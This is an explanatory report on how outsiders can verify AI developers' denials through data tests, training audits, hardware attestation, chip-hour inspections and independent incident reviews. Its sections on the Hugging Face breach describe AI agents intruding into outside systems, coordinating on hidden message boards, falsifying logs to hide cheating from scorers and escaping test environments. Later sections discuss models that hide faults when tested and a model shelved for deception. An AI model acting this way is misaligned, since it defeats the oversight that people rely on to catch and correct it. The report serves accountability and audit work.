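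A large model often responds only slightly differently to text it was trained on and text it wasn't, because it trains on trillions of words and may see a given article only once. Some text is also easy to predict even if the model never saw it. Suppose a test flags 20% of documents that were in the training data and 5% of those that weren't. If a reader thinks it 30% likely that the developer used an article, a flag raises this to 63% but no flag lowers it only to 27%, so the test supports an accusation much better than a denial.

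Testing many documents at once gives stronger evidence. Out of 1,000 articles, this test would flag about 50 if the developer had used none of them and about 200 if it had used them all, a difference too large to be chance. But if the developer had used 50 of the articles, the test would flag about 58, which is within the normal variation around 50. A count near 50 can therefore support a developer's claim that it did not train on the whole archive, but not a claim that it used none of the articles.

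The comparison text is also a problem, because newer articles mention newer people and events. A publisher can avoid this by generating 1,000 random strings of characters in advance, hiding one throughout its website and keeping the other 999 secret. If a model later assigns the hidden string the highest probability of the 1,000, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of that happening by luck. If the string doesn't stand out, the developer may have filtered it out of the training data.

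Developers could prove more than outsiders can test, by keeping the right records from the start:

1. During training, the developer stores the data in the order used, the code, the random choices and regular saved copies of the model, called checkpoints.
2. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record later.
3. An auditor picks stretches of the training run at random, repeats them from one checkpoint to the next using the declared data, and compares the results.
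4. If they match, the auditor searches the declared data for the disputed text.

If the developer put undeclared data into 10 of a training run's 1,000 stretches, an auditor who repeats 50 stretches has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one of them. Repeating 200 raises the chance to about 89% but takes a fifth as much computing as the original run. Different chips also give slightly different results, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, which might conceal a few undeclared documents. A developer could also start from a model already trained on the archive, or train on another model's paraphrase of it, which a search for the original text would miss.

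Partial re-running is still a research proposal for the largest models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it as a way to check what a data centre has been doing, but note that it requires a computing facility that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Auditors can't use the method afterwards if the developer didn't keep the records, so it can't settle most current disputes about training data.

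### "We serve the model we say we serve"

Customers who suspect that a company has swapped in a weaker model can compare the service with a reference copy if the model's weights are available for anyone to download. They send both the same prompts many times and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. They then shuffle the labels on the answers to see how large a difference would arise by chance. Nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Claude, so its customers can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier.

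Comparing a model's current answers with saved ones can show that something changed, but not why. In the Claude Code dispute of spring 2026, the faults were in the settings and instructions around the model, so a customer who tested the model on its own would probably have found nothing wrong.

Rare changes are also easy to miss. Anthropic expected the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering them, and would then have seen only one disappointing answer. Someone who already suspected limits on AI research could have sent only requests on that subject. But a company can also learn to recognise testers and treat them better than other customers.

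Secure hardware offers a stronger check, called attestation. A chip with a built-in private key computes a fingerprint of the software and model weights it has loaded and signs the fingerprint. A customer can verify the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare the fingerprint with the one an auditor recorded when testing the model. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's "confidential computing" could show in this way that the model in use is the one that was evaluated, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. They expected minimal versions to become available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

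Attestation would be a good way to test Anthropic's claim that it never cuts quality when its servers are busy. If the fingerprint at the busiest hour matched the one at three in the morning, customers would know that the company hadn't swapped the model. The fingerprint would have to cover the default settings and hidden instructions too, or a company could reduce the model's effort without changing the fingerprint. An unchanged fingerprint also doesn't show that the original model was good.

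### "We ran no such training run"

A data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one running a model for customers. Scher and Thiergart therefore concentrate on chips. They describe how governments could verify each other's compliance with an agreement not to train models above some size, and say many of these methods would also work for domestic regulation.

The first step is to find the chips. If governments let them in, inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The time a chip takes to answer signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is. This method needs no visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location. If the method worked, Nvidia could say much more about smuggling than that it has seen no evidence of it.

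The next step is to show that the chips were used for something else. The data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors check it, then calculate whether the remaining unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the agreement covers 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 20 million and a forbidden run would take 5 million, the remaining 1.6 million aren't enough. But four such sites working together would have 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. If a better training method halved the computing needed, two sites would have enough.

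Scher and Thiergart count more efficient methods and training spread over many sites among the main difficulties. Distributed training might require inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Visits to every relevant site | Misses smuggled chips and undeclared sites |
| Re-running some of the declared work | A computer that both sides trust | Hardly any exist |
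| Guessing the work from power use | Meters, and probably temporary access to the code | A cheat can disguise the pattern |
| Limiting the data links between groups of chips | Physical access and monitoring, but no access to code | Restricts what the owner can do with the chips |
| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | New hardware, fitted to existing chips | Nobody has finished building it |

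Limits on data links look the most practical. In one example, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, which could carry text answers but would be too slow for the updates needed in a large distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the secure processor could be ready for testing in less than two years, but most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

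Lawful inspections have a simpler use against a company's denials. Companies most often deny having a particular model, and a count of chip-hours can put an upper limit on how large that model might be. The count can't show how capable the model is, so even a perfect register wouldn't have settled the November 2026 reports about Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes because they have strong precedents and work for a wide range of claims. An engineer who refuses to join a forbidden project can report it even if hardware checks don't detect it.

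### "There were no other incidents"

To check this denial, outsiders need the logs of everything the company's AI agents did. The closest anyone has come is a review by two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood also published, describes what they found and how much OpenAI let them see.

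The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could ask for more data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't question the main model involved.

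The return visits made a large difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit it added a set of 1,196, containing every transcript from two models that matched a simple search for use of the agents' secret message board. Until then, the reviewers had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent organising much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, they might have published the wrong account in good faith.

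They also tested whether the data were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although most of the transcripts were missing small pieces. Auditors could use the same method on other records. If an event in one log should have left a trace in another but didn't, the second log has a gap. The method can't find an event missing from both logs, and in this case OpenAI supplied both.

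The scope was narrow. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add, and several important subjects were left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- how it arose in training
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were any good.

OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review couldn't have found the German wiki, because the agents that used it had stopped posting on 22 June, four days before the period began. OpenAI did have an innocent reason to start on 26 June, the day agents gained full control of an internal software store that they later used in the attack.

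A clean review of a few days adds little support to a company's claim that "there were no other incidents." Suppose a reader thinks it 30% likely that the company had another serious incident in the past year, equally likely to have happened on any day. If a perfect review of 18 of those days finds nothing, the probability falls only to 29%.

OpenAI's own account covered more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, according to the company, its agents had also entered other third-party environments, and staff had missed several warnings that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions help from the security firm CrowdStrike, which validated key findings. METR and Redwood didn't see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. So the independent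 evidence is strong on how the agents behaved during the attack and much weaker on what else happened.

OpenAI couldn't have given a reliable denial when the breach happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of it a week later.

### When the logs or the auditors are unreliable

A company can hand over an AI agent's logs unaltered and still give auditors a false record, because the agent itself may have falsified them. To hide their cheating from the software that scored them, the agents that broke into Hugging Face made the record show one command while they ran another. Redwood Research and METR found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the entries they found were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

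The three reviewers also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that took some time to catch and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The reviewers found no case in which an assistant had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

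The reviewers also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company could remove any non-public information from their published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. They wrote that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. This statement is useful because they would know what had been removed.

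METR admits in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls in the drafting, though the reviewers stand by their substantive conclusions. An auditor in this position may well choose the milder of two suitable words, so it makes sense to take criticism that survived the drafting seriously and give less weight to a reassuring tone.

METR wants independent investigations of AI incidents to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR asked developers to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

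### What different audits can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and look at the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use.

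| Level | What it offers | Feasible in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of existing practice, which they recommend as a baseline for all leading developers | Yes |
| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Within reach |
| 3 | Less reliance again, and a wider assessment | No |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

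Only the top level would directly address the suspicion that a company is lying, and nobody can yet provide it. At the lower levels, a clean result is useful mainly when the company is honest. It can show that a sincere denial rests on a proper search, which Microsoft's first "no evidence" statement about its Israeli contracts did not.

Better access doesn't help with every claim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides a bad property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then 1. The paper accepts that tests can show that a model has some ability, or measure its bias. But it argues that tests can't show that a model has no hidden objectives and doesn't deceive people, and that laws now require evidence of this. Of the seven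 laws and guidelines it examines most closely, it rates California's SB 53 as the furthest from what outside checkers can verify.

The argument is strongest for a model that can tell when someone is testing it. If a model hid its fault at random 90% of the time, 50 independent tests would have about a 99.5% chance of exposing it, whereas a model that recognises tests would hide the fault in all 50.

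Seth and Sankarapu therefore want auditors to look inside models as well. They cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. Even with that accuracy, the detectors would be hard to use on ordinary traffic, because if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged answers would actually be deceptive.

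Seth and Sankarapu also propose comparing models before and after training, which would be the most direct check on Anthropic's statement that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". An auditor would need the weights of both versions, which independent auditors don't normally get. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for reading a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

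### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines for six companies that had signed its AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to make sure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Jerusalem Post), which would cover cases like the German wiki.

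The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since all six companies promised to hire an auditor by the same day, hiring one won't distinguish a company that has something to hide from one that doesn't. The terms of the audit might, because a company with a damaging secret loses little by having an auditor inspect an unrelated system, but a lot by letting the auditor choose what to inspect and publish the result.

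OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company had said in October, when it dismissed three safety researchers, that it would announce details within weeks, and it did. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had offered outsiders.

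| Assessor | Time inside OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood (July and August 2026) | Three people, six days | The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control |
| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |

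Apollo will look at models that OpenAI's staff use internally, but neither of the new projects in the table is a general search for unreported incidents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo reports no problem, readers can therefore judge how likely it was to find one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff in advance.

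### Actions that cost something

When nobody can check a denial, a company may still be able to back it with one of the four kinds of cost that Quek tested on threats. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these costs to a government's promise. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

Like Yoder, they worry that an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to break its word. They add that even a sincere government may change its mind as it gets close to dominance. Both worries apply to companies. A developer's sincere promise not to release dangerous models may not survive a new chief executive or a rival's sudden lead.

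Patell and Guest add "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make breaking a promise difficult or impossible. Slow data links between groups of chips would arguably count, because a data centre fitted with them couldn't join a large training run, whatever its owner intended.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January, after improvements to security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

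Most of the loss from the delay is permanent, since Anthropic can't get the six weeks back. The delay should hurt a company that cares only about staying ahead more than one that cares about safety, so it is some evidence of Anthropic's priorities. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. If they are right, even a company determined to race would give up little progress by doing the same, although it might still lose sales if its next model came out later. A company would also lose little if it needed the time anyway, for example because its data or chips weren't ready.

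Outsiders can't yet verify that an AI company has paused training. It could announce a pause and train in secret, and they wouldn't know unless an employee spoke up or inspectors had a register of its chip-hours.

The delay does not support the denial that an incident prompted it, because a company that had just had a frightening incident would have more reason to stop and fix its security. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an incident occurred, and that a company would delay 40% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time without one. The announcement of the delay should then raise the reader's estimate to 50%. These numbers are invented, and the explanation may well be true, but readers have only Amodei's word for it.

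### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model and say publicly that it deceives people tells outsiders more than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. A company with a sound model would lose sales by shelving it and embarrass itself by giving that reason, so the test results were probably bad. OpenAI may have shelved the model for other shortcomings and cited safety as a more flattering reason, but this seems less likely because admitting that a model deceives people is also unflattering.

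The decision also affects how to interpret later releases, such as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Suppose 30% of a company's finished models have serious faults. If it releases everything, a release is no evidence that a model is sound. If it shelves half of the faulty models and none of the others, only about 18% of those it releases are faulty. One shelved model isn't enough to estimate what share of its faulty models OpenAI catches. The outside assessors now working there could help by publishing how many models failed the company's tests and what happened to them.
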